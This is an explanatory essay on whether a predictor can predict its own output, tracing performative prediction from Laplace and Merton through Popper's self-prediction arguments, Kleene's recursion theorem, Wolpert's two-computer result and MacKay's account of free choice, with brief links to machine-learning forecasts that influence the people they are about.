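# Can a predictor predict its own output? The arguments of Popper, MacKay and Simon, and what they say about AI forecasters

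## Predictions that are among the causes of what they predict

Some predictions help to cause or prevent what they describe. A report that a bank is failing can set off the withdrawals that ruin it, and a traffic bulletin saying that a road will be empty can lead drivers to fill it. Between 1950 and the mid-1960s, several thinkers asked whether this limits what can be predicted. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine cannot fully predict its own future. Donald MacKay, a British brain scientist, argued that a person making a free choice is never bound to believe a forecast of that choice. The American social scientist Herbert Simon, and in parallel the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a published forecast can still come true, provided that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in how people react.

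Computer scientists have since taken up the question. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces it from twentieth-century economics and sociology to machine-learning systems whose forecasts about people feed into decisions about those same people. For instance, an estimate of someone's risk of heart disease can change their treatment and therefore their risk. "Predictor" therefore means any person or machine that derives a statement about the future from data and laws.

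### A calculation from outside the world

The classical picture of perfect prediction comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *Essay on probabilities*, which grew out of a lecture of 1795, he imagined an intelligence that knows, at one instant, every force in nature and the situation of every being, and that is powerful enough to calculate with all of it. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain". One formula would cover the largest bodies and the lightest atom, the past as well as the future. It would cover people too, since Laplace held that even the freest will needs a motive before it acts. The picture rests on determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later.

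Laplace thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the vast intelligence he imagined, and that probability was partly a measure of human ignorance. Astronomy still offered a limited example of what such an intelligence could do. Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single body and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and his prediction was correct to within about a month.

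Nothing Halley or Clairaut wrote could affect the comet they were predicting, so Laplace had no reason to dwell on the effects of a prediction. The intelligence he imagined has no such effects either, because it is not part of the world it calculates, uses no paper and tells nobody the answer. A real predictor has to collect data, store them, run the calculation and output a result, and each of these steps is an event in the world it is predicting, with effects of its own. These effects are usually too slight to matter. They matter when the result reaches the people it is about, or when the predictor's own behaviour is part of what it has to predict.

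*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses "performativity" for any causal influence of a prediction on its target, and two of its examples are everyday ones. If a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to that route and traffic increases. In the first example, the prediction affects the visitor through the platform's action, even though the visitor is never told about it.

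### The diner who orders salad

The cosmologist John D. Barrow illustrates the problem with a simple example in his book *Impossibility* (1998). A scientist who knows the complete state of the universe, including a diner's brain, wants to state infallibly whether the diner will order soup or salad. But the diner is stubborn and has decided to order salad if told "you will choose soup" and soup if told "you will choose salad", so either prediction will be wrong once the diner hears it. Novotný (2022) translated Barrow's chapter into Czech in *John D. Barrow o problému svobodné vůle*.

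The scientist can still know what the diner will order, as long as the diner does not learn of the forecast before ordering. Barrow lets the scientist tell other people, or write the forecast down and show it to the diner after the meal, and in both cases the forecast can be perfectly correct. This is a *private prediction*, which has no effect on what it predicts because the people it is about do not learn of it in time. A *public prediction* reaches those people beforehand and may change what they do, so a forecast that would be true if kept private can be false if made public.

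The *response function* R gives the outcome R(p) that follows when a predictor announces the prediction p. For the stubborn diner, R(soup) = salad and R(salad) = soup. An announced prediction p comes true exactly when R(p) = p, in which case p is a *fixed point* of R. With two dishes and two possible announcements, there are only four response functions, so we can list every kind of diner.

| Diner | Hears "soup" | Hears "salad" | Fixed points |
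|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | orders soup | orders salad | soup and salad |
| Set on soup | orders soup | orders soup | soup |
| Set on salad | orders salad | orders salad | salad |
| Contrarian | orders salad | orders soup | none |

The scientist can announce a correct prediction in every row but the last. The diner in that row has a *contrarian response*, a reaction that makes every announced prediction false, so R has no fixed point. The scientist has the opposite problem with the agreeable diner, because either announcement will come true and the facts about the diner's reactions do not favour one over the other.

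R doesn't include what the diner would have ordered without hearing a prediction, which we need to know to tell whether an announcement made a difference. Suppose that both the agreeable and the contrarian diner would have ordered soup if told nothing. Telling the contrarian diner "soup" makes a correct forecast incorrect. This is a *self-defeating prediction*, one that becomes false because it is announced. Telling the agreeable diner "salad" makes an incorrect forecast correct. This is a *self-fulfilling prediction*, one that becomes true because it is announced. Telling the agreeable diner "soup" does neither, since that diner would have ordered soup anyway, but the prediction is still a fixed point. A fixed point is any prediction that becomes *or stays* true when announced, so the search for a correct public forecast isn't limited to self-fulfilling ones.

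Even a scientist who knows R cannot tell the contrarian diner a correct prediction of the diner's order. The scientist can say "soup" aloud, then tell the waiter "salad" without the diner hearing, and the prediction to the waiter will be right every time.

Barrow also considers a case with no second person, in which the diner calculates what he himself will eat for lunch. He cannot predict his choice if he resolves to eat whatever the calculation rules out, but he can if he is willing to eat what it names. The logic is the same as in the table, except that the forecast can no longer be hidden in an envelope, because a predictor that uses its own conclusion to decide what to do must have access to that conclusion.

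### Fixed, knowable, announceable

The diner could have falsified any forecast of his choice, but that does not show the choice was undetermined. A deterministic box with two buttons and two lamps can do the same if it is wired so that the soup button lights the salad lamp and vice versa. If pressing a button counts as announcing a prediction, the box falsifies every prediction anyone makes to it. Yet a child who has seen the wiring can say beforehand which lamp will light.

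The diner's case therefore mixes three questions that have separate answers:

1. Is the future fixed? Determinism is the thesis that it is.

2. Could somebody know it in advance? Popper gave the name "scientific" determinism to the stronger thesis that any future event could be calculated in advance, to any precision, from within the world. A fixed future might still be out of reach, because the data are too scattered or because the calculation takes longer than the event. Laplace believed in a fixed future and denied that human beings would ever calculate the whole of it.

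3. Could somebody announce it, and would it stay true? This depends on R, and the box with the lamps shows that the answer can be no even where the future is fixed and easy to know.

Announcing a prediction can also make a correct one possible where it otherwise would not be. Suppose a diner would decide by tossing a coin, and nothing in the past settles how the coin falls. Nobody could foresee his order except by luck. But if he also does whatever he hears that he will do, the announcement "soup" is bound to come true. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, reaches a similar result for whole populations. In his model, "trackers" act as they expect most others to act, as depositors do in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid the road they expect others to take. If everybody is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster,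 a correct public prediction is possible even if a correct private one is not.

Whether a forecast remains correct once it is published is therefore not evidence for or against determinism. Barrow makes nearly the same distinction between what others can predict about a person and what is inevitable for that person. Much of the later dispute is about whether a given argument concerns predictability or determinism.

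### Why the matter was live around 1950

Economists had noticed the problem a generation earlier. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 thesis that economic forecasting was impossible using economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he argued that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and so invalidated the forecast. Ludwig von Mises later gave an example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*. If people are told in May that a boom will last until December, they will sell before December, which ends the boom early.

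The example is persuasive, but it doesn't establish Morgenstern's conclusion, because a forecast that changes the outcome may move it towards the forecast rather than away from it. Robert K. Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, described changes towards the forecast in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagined a sound bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and by the end of the second day the rumour is true. Merton reserved the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a belief that is false at the start and leads to the behaviour that makes it true. He mentioned its counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

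Merton was mainly concerned with racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they thought them likely to break strikes. With few other jobs open to them, many of the excluded workers then took jobs behind picket lines, and the unionists counted this as proof. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can always cite what happened as evidence. This is a problem for a science that tests its theories by their predictions. Palacio-Vera points out that publishing a prediction can confirm one that would otherwise have been false and falsify one that would otherwise have been correct.

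A prediction can alter what a machine does if the machine has some way to receive it, as the box with two lamps does. Merton thought the pattern was peculiar to human affairs, and he pointed out that predictions of the return of Halley's comet, Laplace's own example, do not influence its orbit. That is true, but the reason is that a forecast has no way to reach the comet.

A few months after Merton's essay, American pollsters wrongly predicted that Thomas Dewey would beat President Harry Truman in the November 1948 election. According to TIME's *opinion situation wanted*, George Gallup's last poll gave Dewey 49.5% and Truman 44.5%, and Elmo Roper had been so sure Dewey would win that in September he promised to release no more figures unless something significant changed. Truman won by about 50% to 45%.

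The episode is weak evidence for self-defeating prediction, because the polls had faults that would have made them wrong even if they had never been published. Random Services' *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* attributes the error to quota sampling. Interviewers had to fill quotas for age, sex, race and other traits but could otherwise choose whom to interview, and Republicans were slightly easier to find. An article in BRINK News adds that Gallup and Archibald Crossley, the third of the major pollsters, largely stopped polling in mid-October and missed a late swing to Truman.

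The failure made social prediction an urgent subject. In a history of the affair, Dominic Lusinchi describes how the Social Science Research Council, which represented American social scientists, quickly set up an inquiry. At the time, its members were losing a fight in Congress for a place in the planned National Science Foundation. Six years later, Simon asked whether a published poll itself moves voters, either towards the leader or towards the underdog.

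The remaining influence came from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules of proof so exact that a machine could check every step. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved, in the result's modern form, that any consistent formal system rich enough for elementary arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it. Such a system also contains no proof of its own consistency.

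Alan Turing proved a related result about machines in 1936. In its usual modern form, the result is that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on the program's own text and then does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "stops", and stop if the answer was "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist. A proof of this type is called a *diagonal argument*. To show that no method handles every case, it builds a case that uses the method and does the opposite of the method's answer.

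Turing's program behaves like the contrarian diner, except that it gets the forecast by running its own copy of the checker. For any particular checker that always returns a verdict, it is determined whether the program built to do the opposite stops, and someone outside the program can find out by running the checker. Turing ruled out only a single method that is right about every program, including those that contain the method. According to Barrow, in the chapter that Novotný translated, Popper was the first to apply this style of reasoning to self-knowledge, free will and determinism, in two 1950 articles about what a calculating machine can predict about itself.

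## Popper: a calculating machine cannot fully foretell its own future

Popper presented an early version of the argument to the British Society for the History of Science on 15 November 1948. According to the Online Archive of California, which lists his papers, he expanded the talk into "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics", two articles published in 1950. He wanted to show that prediction has limits even in a world that obeys Newton's laws exactly. The usual view at the time was that quantum theory had broken with determinism and that Newton's physics was fully deterministic. Popper reworked the argument during the 1950s in *The Open Universe*, which he did not publish until 1982, and applied it to history in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*.

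### Laplace's intelligence becomes a machine

Popper began with Laplace's all-calculating intelligence, as Baczyński (1999) recounts in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*. He took it to be a kind of super-scientist rather than a god, because it learns about the future by collecting data and calculating. But nobody could test a claim about infinitely exact measurements of the whole universe. To make the claim testable, Popper replaced the intelligence with a "predictor", a machine that is part of the physical world, obeys its laws, measures things in a limited region and produces forecasts. It only has to forecast certain events, such as the speeds of some particles, at one chosen moment and to a chosen finite precision, in a system that is limited in size and sufficiently isolated from outside influences. "Scientific" determinism then becomes the thesis that for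 every such task, somebody could build a predictor that performs it.

The definition in *The Open Universe*, which *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics* (2016) quotes in full, is more general. It covers forecasts of the state of any closed physical system, "even from within the system". Popper also required that the predictor be able to calculate, before making a forecast, how exact its initial measurements have to be. He called this the principle of accountability. Without it, a determinist could excuse every failed forecast by saying the measurements had been too rough.

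Under this definition, the predictor must finish its prediction before the event happens. It must be able to meet any finite standard of precision, but it need not be perfectly precise. Because the predictor is a physical object inside the system, the events it must forecast include its own workings.

The demand for precision is a problem even when the predictor does not have to forecast itself. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, explains that Popper relied on a result by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard. In some systems, a vanishingly small difference at the start can lead to an indefinitely large difference later. Popper concluded that the question "how accurately must I know the present?" has no general answer. His argument about self-prediction is separate, and Baczyński notes that it is supposed to apply even to a predictor that perfectly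 embodies a deterministic theory.

### Describing one's own describing

Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, find three arguments against self-prediction in the 1950 articles. One concerns a machine that has to describe its own describing. Suppose a predictor must give an account of everything it will do in the next hour. That includes working on the account, so the account has to cover that work. Covering it takes more work, which the account must also cover, and so on without end.

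Popper compared this to the plight of Tristram Shandy, the narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel, who takes longer to write about his life than to live it. Bertrand Russell had already made a paradox of the story. If Shandy needs a year to write up each day but lives for ever, he will eventually write up every day of his life, since he reaches the hundredth day in the hundredth year. Yet he falls further and further behind. A predictor that fell behind like this would fail, because its predictions would come after the events.

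Later writers disagree about which illustrations are Popper's own. Karl Svozil, a physicist in Vienna, reports in *Physical Unknowables* that the 1950 articles discuss Tristram Shandy. In an earlier essay, *Undecidability everywhere?* (1996), he calls the problem a variant of Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise, and says Popper called it the "paradox of Tristram Shandy". Barrow, in the chapter that Novotný translated, cites this essay but credits Popper with the comparison to Achilles and the tortoise. Barrow seems to have misread Svozil's sentence. Svozil also wrote the often-quoted line that to predict oneself one must predict oneself predicting oneself.

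Popper himself gave another illustration in an afterword to *The Open Universe*. A man draws a plan of the room he is sitting in. Baczyński explains that the plan is never complete, because it cannot show the movement the man's hand is making at that moment. Popper used the example to argue that science as a whole must remain incomplete, since scientists are part of the world they describe.

Suppose a computer program is written to simulate its own entire run step by step and then report the result. If the run takes T steps in total, the simulation takes at least T steps and the report at least one more, so T would have to be at least T + 1. No finite number satisfies this. The program therefore falls into an endless regress, in which each simulation starts another inside it, and never reaches the report.

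The arithmetic depends on the program simulating itself step by step. A program that could calculate the outcome of a thousand of its steps in a single step would have time to spare. The regress therefore rules out self-prediction by full simulation at ordinary speed, but leaves open whether there are short cuts.

### A question built by Gödel's method

Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's work in only one of the three arguments that Rummens and Cuypers describe, although Takács, who recently restated Popper's case, presents Gödel's work as the source of his conclusion. In this argument, the information that a computer holds serves as the axioms of a formal system. If the information is consistent, the computer cannot use it to prove that it is. Suppose that at noon somebody asks the computer whether, by one o'clock, it will have answered the question "Is the information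 you hold at one o'clock consistent?" The noon question is about a physical event, namely whether a particular machine will produce an answer by a particular time. Popper suggested that the computer could not answer it at noon, because the mathematical question behind it is undecidable.

Rummens and Cuypers object that a predictor need not consider the mathematical question. An engineer could build one that responds to every mathematical question with an error message, and at noon it could easily predict that it would display that message at one o'clock.

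The argument has a further gap, in the step from unprovable to unforeseeable. No general method determines whether a program will *ever* stop, and setting a waiting time doesn't help because, as Svozil explains, the longest running time among programs of a given length that eventually stop grows faster with length than any function a computer can calculate. But the noon question has a time limit. If nothing enters the computer from outside, someone with a faster copy could run it through the whole hour and look at the result. The original computer can't do this by simulating itself, because it would finish too late. It lacks the time to answer, as in the regress, and Gödel's theorem adds nothing to that.

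Rummens and Cuypers point to a passage near the end of the 1950 articles in which Popper himself seems to admit that his arguments are not fully convincing.

### Information that goes out of date

Barrow summarises Popper's result differently. A deterministic computer cannot make a prediction of its own future state that stays valid once someone feeds that prediction into it, because the input changes the state on which the prediction was based. Feeding in a corrected prediction changes the state again, so that prediction needs correcting too. Barrow compares this to a measurement in physics that disturbs the thing being measured.

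The difficulty affects some descriptions but not all. Writing "This sheet is blank" on a blank sheet of paper makes the sentence false, but writing "There is one sentence on this sheet" makes that sentence true. The same holds for a computer. Let F(d) be the state that the computer enters when it receives the description d. A description of its earlier state will usually be wrong by then, but d will be correct if it describes F(d). This is the fixed-point condition from the case of the diner, with the computer's state in place of the diner's order. Popper's argument shows that correcting an outdated description may never lead to a correct one, but it leaves open whether a correct one exists.

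Popper, as Rummens and Cuypers read him, also argues that a predictor cannot store enough information about itself to make accurate predictions. Take a machine made of ten on-off switches, eight of which serve as its display. The machine has 1,024 possible states and the display has only 256, so no code can give each state of the machine its own display. But if the machine's program only ever takes it through 200 states, a code can give each of those its own display. A predictor without room to represent every state it could be in may therefore still have room to represent the states it will actually reach.

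Rummens and Cuypers set aside the regress and the storage problem because both depend on the predictor being limited. They give their own imaginary predictor unlimited storage and as much computing power as it needs, and look for a prediction it would still get wrong. Both problems still matter for real machines, which are limited.

### From one machine to the future of the world

Showing that a machine cannot predict itself is not enough to refute "scientific" determinism. Popper added that a predictor that cannot foresee its own states also cannot foresee how those states will affect its surroundings. It can therefore predict its surroundings only as precisely as is possible while ignoring its own influence, but "scientific" determinism requires that any degree of precision be achievable. This limit makes no practical difference when an astronomer calculates the path of a comet, but it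 could matter a great deal when a computer has to predict the temperature of a small sealed room while its own processor heats the air.

A determinist might answer that a second, larger computer could predict the first one, since nothing so far rules this out. Rummens and Cuypers object generally to arguments that start from a given predictor and find an event it cannot predict. A stronger argument would identify a single event that no predictor could foresee.

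Popper's definition gives him a partial reply, because it requires a forecast of the whole closed system from inside it. If the second computer is in the system, the forecast must include its future, and it has the same difficulty predicting itself as the first computer had. Each part of the system might then be predictable by some other part, although no part could predict the whole. In the 1957 preface, Popper extended his claim in the same way to "societies" of interacting predictors.

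That preface was about history. *The Poverty of Historicism* had first appeared as three articles in 1944 and 1945. Popper thought they had shown the search for laws of historical development to be a poor method but had not refuted it, and he meant the preface to supply the refutation. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review in *Partisan Review*, summarises the main steps of his argument. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history. Nobody can predict the growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods. So nobody can predict the course of history by those methods either.

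The argument depends mostly on its second step. To support it, Popper referred to his proof, not yet published in full, that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", could predict its own future results. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes the passage. Baczyński also reports a shorter argument from *The Open Universe*. If we could know today what science will have discovered a thousand years from now, we would already have made those discoveries, and they would no longer be future ones.

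The shorter argument applies only to the content of a discovery. A chemist can predict that her laboratory will know the structure of a molecule by Friday without knowing the structure now, and a historian may need to predict only that a discovery will be made. Popper used "the growth of knowledge" to mean the acceptance of theories that people now reject or have never heard of. The argument is stronger here, because it is hard to say what will follow from a theory nobody has stated. But it still doesn't show that every large historical event is unpredictable, because some may depend little on new knowledge.

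The philosopher Anthony O'Hear doubted that Popper's argument bears on determinism. According to Baczyński, O'Hear held that Popper's difficulties come entirely from knowledge about one's own knowledge. They don't count against predicting the rest of the world, and a determinist need not believe that somebody could build a predictor for every conceivable task. Another philosopher, W. B. Gallie, objected that an event can be determined even if nobody could have calculated it in time. After the event, someone with a full enough description of the earlier state could see that it had to happen.

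Popper accepted Gallie's point about determinism. He replied that he was attacking the belief that science can improve its predictions without limit, and had not tried to refute versions of determinism that do not include it. Maynard Smith likewise reports that Popper did not think philosophical determinism could be refuted. Maynard Smith compares that doctrine to the view that the universe is a cine film whose later frames already exist while we watch the present one. Popper called such doctrines metaphysical. He also rejected metaphysical determinism, but for separate reasons, which he gave in a later chapter of *The Open Universe*. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) says that he confused determinism with prediction. This criticism applies more to the name he chose for the doctrine he attacked than to his argument, since he said which doctrine he meant and admitted that he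 had not refuted the other.

### Programs that can describe and predict themselves

Some machines predict themselves perfectly. If a program prints the digit 1 every second forever, and each digit is treated as a forecast of the next, every forecast is correct and arrives a second early. Another program adds one to a counter every second. At noon it can print the number that the counter will show at one o'clock by adding 3,600 to the current number, without simulating the steps in between.

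These programs avoid the regress because their behaviour is simple enough to allow a short cut. They disprove the claim that no machine can predict its own output, but not Popper's claim that no predictor can predict *all* of its own future states. The counter's forecast omits most of what happens inside the machine, such as how the memory cells change while it prints.

Barrow's summary of Popper contains a stronger claim, that a complete self-description is logically impossible. For computer programs this is false. The American logician Stephen Kleene had proved in 1938, twelve years before Popper's articles, that a program can obtain its own complete text and use it in any calculation. In one form, his recursion theorem is as follows. Let Q(p, y) be any procedure that takes the text of a program p and some further input y. Then there is a program e that, given any input y, does exactly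 what Q does when given e's own text and y:

e(y) = Q(e, y)

A text can give instructions for reproducing itself without containing an endless series of copies within copies. An English example is: Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write this phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction again, including the part in quotation marks. No third copy is needed because the words appear once as something to do and once as something to copy.

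A program can use the same method in two parts. The first part stores the text of the second part. The second part reads the stored text, works out which instruction must have stored it, and puts that instruction in front of the text. The program now has its own complete text in memory and can print it, count its characters or pass it to a procedure that analyses programs.

John von Neumann used a similar idea in his work on machines that build copies of themselves. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (1995), in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, treat such self-reproduction as an application of Kleene's theorem. They note that no finite machine can contain itself as one of its smaller parts, but it can contain a description from which it can simulate itself. Svozil explains that the description can be smaller than the thing described, just as a book about electromagnetism is smaller than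 the phenomena it covers.

Calude and colleagues distinguish between having a self-description and finding one. A machine can store and use a description of itself that someone outside supplies, but in general it could not have obtained that description by examining itself. One reason is that examining a machine can destroy the information being sought. Svozil illustrates this with a game. A player knows the complete wiring of a small machine in a sealed box and has to work out its starting state by pressing keys and reading the display. A key press that distinguishes state 1 from states 2 and 3 may also move the machine from either 2 or 3 into state 4. After that, no further experiment can reveal which of the two it started in, even though the machine is deterministic.

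Kleene's theorem lets a program obtain its own text, but not the result of running it. The theorem makes a general predictor easier to defeat, because it supplies the self-reference for Turing's diagonal argument. A program can obtain its own text, submit it to a copy of the predictor and print something other than the forecast.

Calude and colleagues prove that no machine can always find a short cut to a computation's output. Let U be a universal computer, meaning one that can reproduce the output of any other computer when given a suitable program. Suppose that U could also produce every output faster than the original computation did, including the outputs of its own computations. Among all the programs that make U print a particular string, at least one takes the shortest time. By assumption, another program would make U print the same string in less time, which is a contradiction. U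 is therefore too slow to predict some of its own actions.

The proof is short because it only rules out a very powerful machine, one that can outrun *every* computation. A computation is impossible to outrun only if it already runs as fast as possible, and many don't. For example, if a program counts to a billion before printing 1, a predictor can print 1 immediately.

Gödel apparently thought that a complete theory of a person's behaviour was possible. According to notes by the mathematician Rudy Rucker, which Calude and colleagues quote, Gödel conceded that a mischievous person who learned the theory could act against it, and concluded that no mischievous person would ever learn it. Calude and colleagues think their proof supports him, but it does so only in part, because it shows that some predictions come too late, not that a person could never learn the theory behind them. Another of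 Gödel's remarks in the notes is closer to what the simple programs show. He saw no conflict between free will and knowing exactly what one will do, because someone who knows himself completely doesn't deliberately do the opposite of what he wants.

Popper's result still shows that no predictor is guaranteed to forecast its own future completely, exactly and in time, whatever that future is. But a predictor may describe its own program completely, forecast many of its own outputs correctly, or give probabilities for the rest.

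### Wolpert's two computers

Several decades later, David Wolpert of NASA's Ames Research Center formulated the question of what a predictor inside the world can do mathematically, so that it no longer depends on the machine being slow or small. His result is in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, from around 2001.

Wolpert considered all possible histories of the universe, from beginning to end. A question is a rule that assigns an answer to every history, so it sorts the histories into groups. For example, "Will this lamp be on at time T?" puts the histories in which the lamp is on at T into one group and the rest into another. To ask a physical computer a question, someone sets it to a suitable starting state. The computer has to output the question and an answer by some moment before T. The prediction is correct if the actual history belongs to the group with that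 answer. The computer is reliable if, for every question in some range, there is a starting state that guarantees a correct answer in time.

He first showed that for any such computer there are questions nobody can put to it. He then considered only questions that people can put to the computers, and proved that even then no two computers can both be reliable about all of them. He described the proof as a physical version of the liar paradox, in which two computers replace the statement about itself.

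A simplified case shows where the contradiction comes from. Two computers, A and B, each answer with a 0 or a 1. We ask A to output the same digit as B, and B to output the opposite digit from A. If both are right, then A = B and B = 1 − A, so A = 1 − A, which is true of neither 0 nor 1. At least one of the computers therefore gives a wrong answer. Unlike the stubborn diner, each computer is just answering an ordinary question about the other's output, but the two questions have no joint solution. The case assumes that we can ask both questions at the same time, whatever each computer's settings are.

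The digits conflict however the computers arrive at them, so Wolpert's result holds even for infinitely fast computers, computers more powerful than any Turing described, and a "computer" that includes human beings. It also holds if a computer's input already contains the correct answer. It does not depend on chaos or quantum effects, and it applies even in a finite, deterministic universe. Because the proof does not use the order of events in time, Wolpert could extend it to devices that recall the past, observe the present or control what happens, none of which can be infallible in general.

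Svozil connects the theorem with Tristram Shandy and quotes Wolpert's remark that the universe cannot contain a computer that processes information as fast as the universe does. The comparison is loose, because Shandy would catch up if he could write infinitely fast, but infinite speed would not help Wolpert's computers.

The theorem also does not prove Popper's own claim about self-prediction. Wolpert deliberately made no assumption about whether a computer can refer to itself, and assumed instead that the universe contains at least two computers of the required kind. A single computer could escape the theorem if its existence prevented another as powerful from ever existing. Wolpert thought this exception irrelevant to anything human beings could build, but it means he did not prove that a lone infallible predictor is self-contradictory.

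*On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) also points out that Popper and Wolpert both require the predictor to be physically present in the world it predicts, so their results bear more on the predictability of the world as a whole than on that of particular physical processes. In the simplified case, A may be right and B wrong, or the other way round, and someone who asks either computer about tomorrow's eclipse may get a correct answer every time. The theorem also gives no error rate, so a computer that made only one mistake in its entire existence would satisfy it.

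## MacKay: a forecast of my choice that I am not bound to believe

Popper asked what a machine could work out about itself. Donald MacKay supposed that somebody else had correctly predicted what a person was about to choose, and asked whether the person choosing would be right to believe the prediction. He thought not, even if the laws of nature fixed the choice as firmly as they fix an eclipse. He concluded that people could be free and responsible in a deterministic world.

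MacKay's idea began as a paradox about observing one's own brain. In about 1952 he described it to fellow members of the Ratio Club, a small group of scientists, including Alan Turing, who met at a London hospital to discuss how brains work. *A critical analysis of Donald M. MacKay's contribution to theology and science* (Coghill, 2023) quotes his later account. In his example, an instrument lets you watch any part of your own brain as it works. Some states of your visual system will never appear on the screen, because seeing them would change them. A colleague could get round this by describing those states to you in words. But if you point the instrument at the part of your brain that stores your beliefs, a description doesn't help either, because believing it changes what it describes.

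MacKay defended the argument for more than thirty years. He presented it in the BBC weekly *The Listener* in May 1957, in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1960 ("On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice"), and in a public lecture, *Freedom of Action in a Mechanistic Universe* (1967).

### A description that goes out of date when believed

MacKay did not claim to know whether the brain is deterministic, but he assumed that it is for the sake of argument. He also assumed that the brain encodes every belief, so nobody can change their mind without a physical change in their brain. MacKay (1960), in *Man as a Mechanism*, compares thoughts and brain events to a geometry problem on a blackboard and the chalk that forms it. You cannot alter the problem without moving some chalk, but it would be odd to say that the chalk causes the problem. Likewise, MacKay did not mean that brain events cause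 thoughts, or the reverse.

Suppose that a super-scientist examines your brain, finds it in state 1 and calculates that you will choose porridge for breakfast rather than prunes. If you read this forecast and believe it, your brain enters a new state, state 2, because state 1 did not include that belief. What you eat will now depend on state 2. You may still choose porridge, but the calculation no longer gives you any reason to expect it.

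For much of the body, the scientist can correct for the effect of reading the forecast. Suppose the forecast gives your future breathing rate, and reading it excites you. The scientist can work out the effect beforehand and write down a fixed point, which is a rate that your breathing will match once you have read it. MacKay denied that the same could be done for the part of the brain that receives the description. To allow for the effect there, the scientist would have to describe your brain as already being in the state that the description has yet to produce.

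MacKay went further in *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, a forerunner of the *Mind* article. He claimed that anyone who tried to allow for the effects of a forecast on the chooser would face an endless regress, allowing for the effects of allowing for the effects, and he credited the basic point to Popper. This claim is too strong, because corrections to a forecast can settle down. MacKay often compared the situation to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back and builds up to a howl, but there is no howl if the volume is low enough. When there are only two dishes to choose from, the scientist can work out what would happen after each of the two possible forecasts.

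### A forecast adjusted to come true

MacKay had a better answer to this objection. Suppose a diner will order soup if left alone, but will order salad if she believes that she will order either soup or salad. A scientist who knows this and wants to tell her something true will tell her that she will order salad. If she believes it, the forecast is correct.

MacKay accepted that such forecasts were possible and that the diner would be right to believe this one, but he thought she would also make no mistake if she rejected it. If a forecast she rejects has no effect on her, then after rejecting "salad" she orders soup, as she would have if nobody had spoken, so she was right to reject it.

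| Forecast | Her order if she believes it | Is she right to believe it? | Her order if she rejects it | Is she wrong to reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Soup" | salad | no | soup | yes |
| "Salad" | salad | yes | soup | no |

MacKay said that a statement has an *unconditional claim* to a person's assent if the person would be right to believe it and wrong to disbelieve it. His example was the statement that the sun will set at a certain time, which is true whether or not we believe it. Neither forecast has such a claim to the diner's assent, because "soup" becomes false if she believes it and "salad" is false unless she believes it.

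Let R(p) be her order if she believes the forecast p, and let N be her order if she does not. The forecast is a fixed point if R(p) = p, but it has an unconditional claim to her assent only if N = p as well. "Salad" is a fixed point, but it has no unconditional claim to her assent because she would not order salad if she did not believe the forecast.

MacKay, who was a Calvinist, applied the same reasoning to God's foreknowledge. In a passage from *The Clockwork Image* (1974), included in the chapter Novotný translated, he imagines a description of our future that includes choices we have not yet made. If it describes us as not believing it, we would falsify it by believing it. If God adjusted it to describe us as believing it, it would be false until we believed it, and we would not be in error if we didn't. MacKay thought that both sides in the dispute over predestination had overlooked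 this.

No adjustment can make a complete description of the diner's brain meet both conditions. Let D be a description of the exact state of her brain at one o'clock. Since the brain encodes every belief, her brain would be in one state if she believed D at that time and in another if she did not, and D can fit only one of them. If D fits the state in which she believes it, she would not be wrong to disbelieve it. If D fits the state in which she doesn't, she would not be right to believe it. The proof does not require the diner to be stubborn or hard to predict, and it holds however fast the scientist can calculate.

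### Freedom without unpredictability

MacKay distinguished two senses in which someone might be called free. One is that nobody could predict what the person will do, which he called freedom of caprice and thought unnecessary. The other is that the outcome is up to the person. For this he required that the decision will not happen unless the person makes it, and that the person is in a position to make it. There must also be no complete specification of the outcome that, if the person knew of it, he or she would be right to accept as inevitable and would be unable to falsify.

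He used this to separate voluntary from involuntary acts. Someone who is told they are about to sneeze can do nothing to prove you wrong, but someone who is told they are about to choose porridge has only been given what MacKay called "an invitation to choose how to act". He had a third category, "spontaneous" acts, which the previous state of the brain does not determine.

Other writers had looked for freedom in events of this last kind. The astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that the unpredictability of atoms might occasionally build up enough to make a human decision unpredictable. MacKay thought randomness could explain how a new idea comes into someone's head, but would make a person less responsible for a decision. If the diner's choice had no connection with the state of her brain while she was weighing the reasons, we would call it irrational. A close connection helps guarantee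 that the person who chooses is the same person who weighed them.

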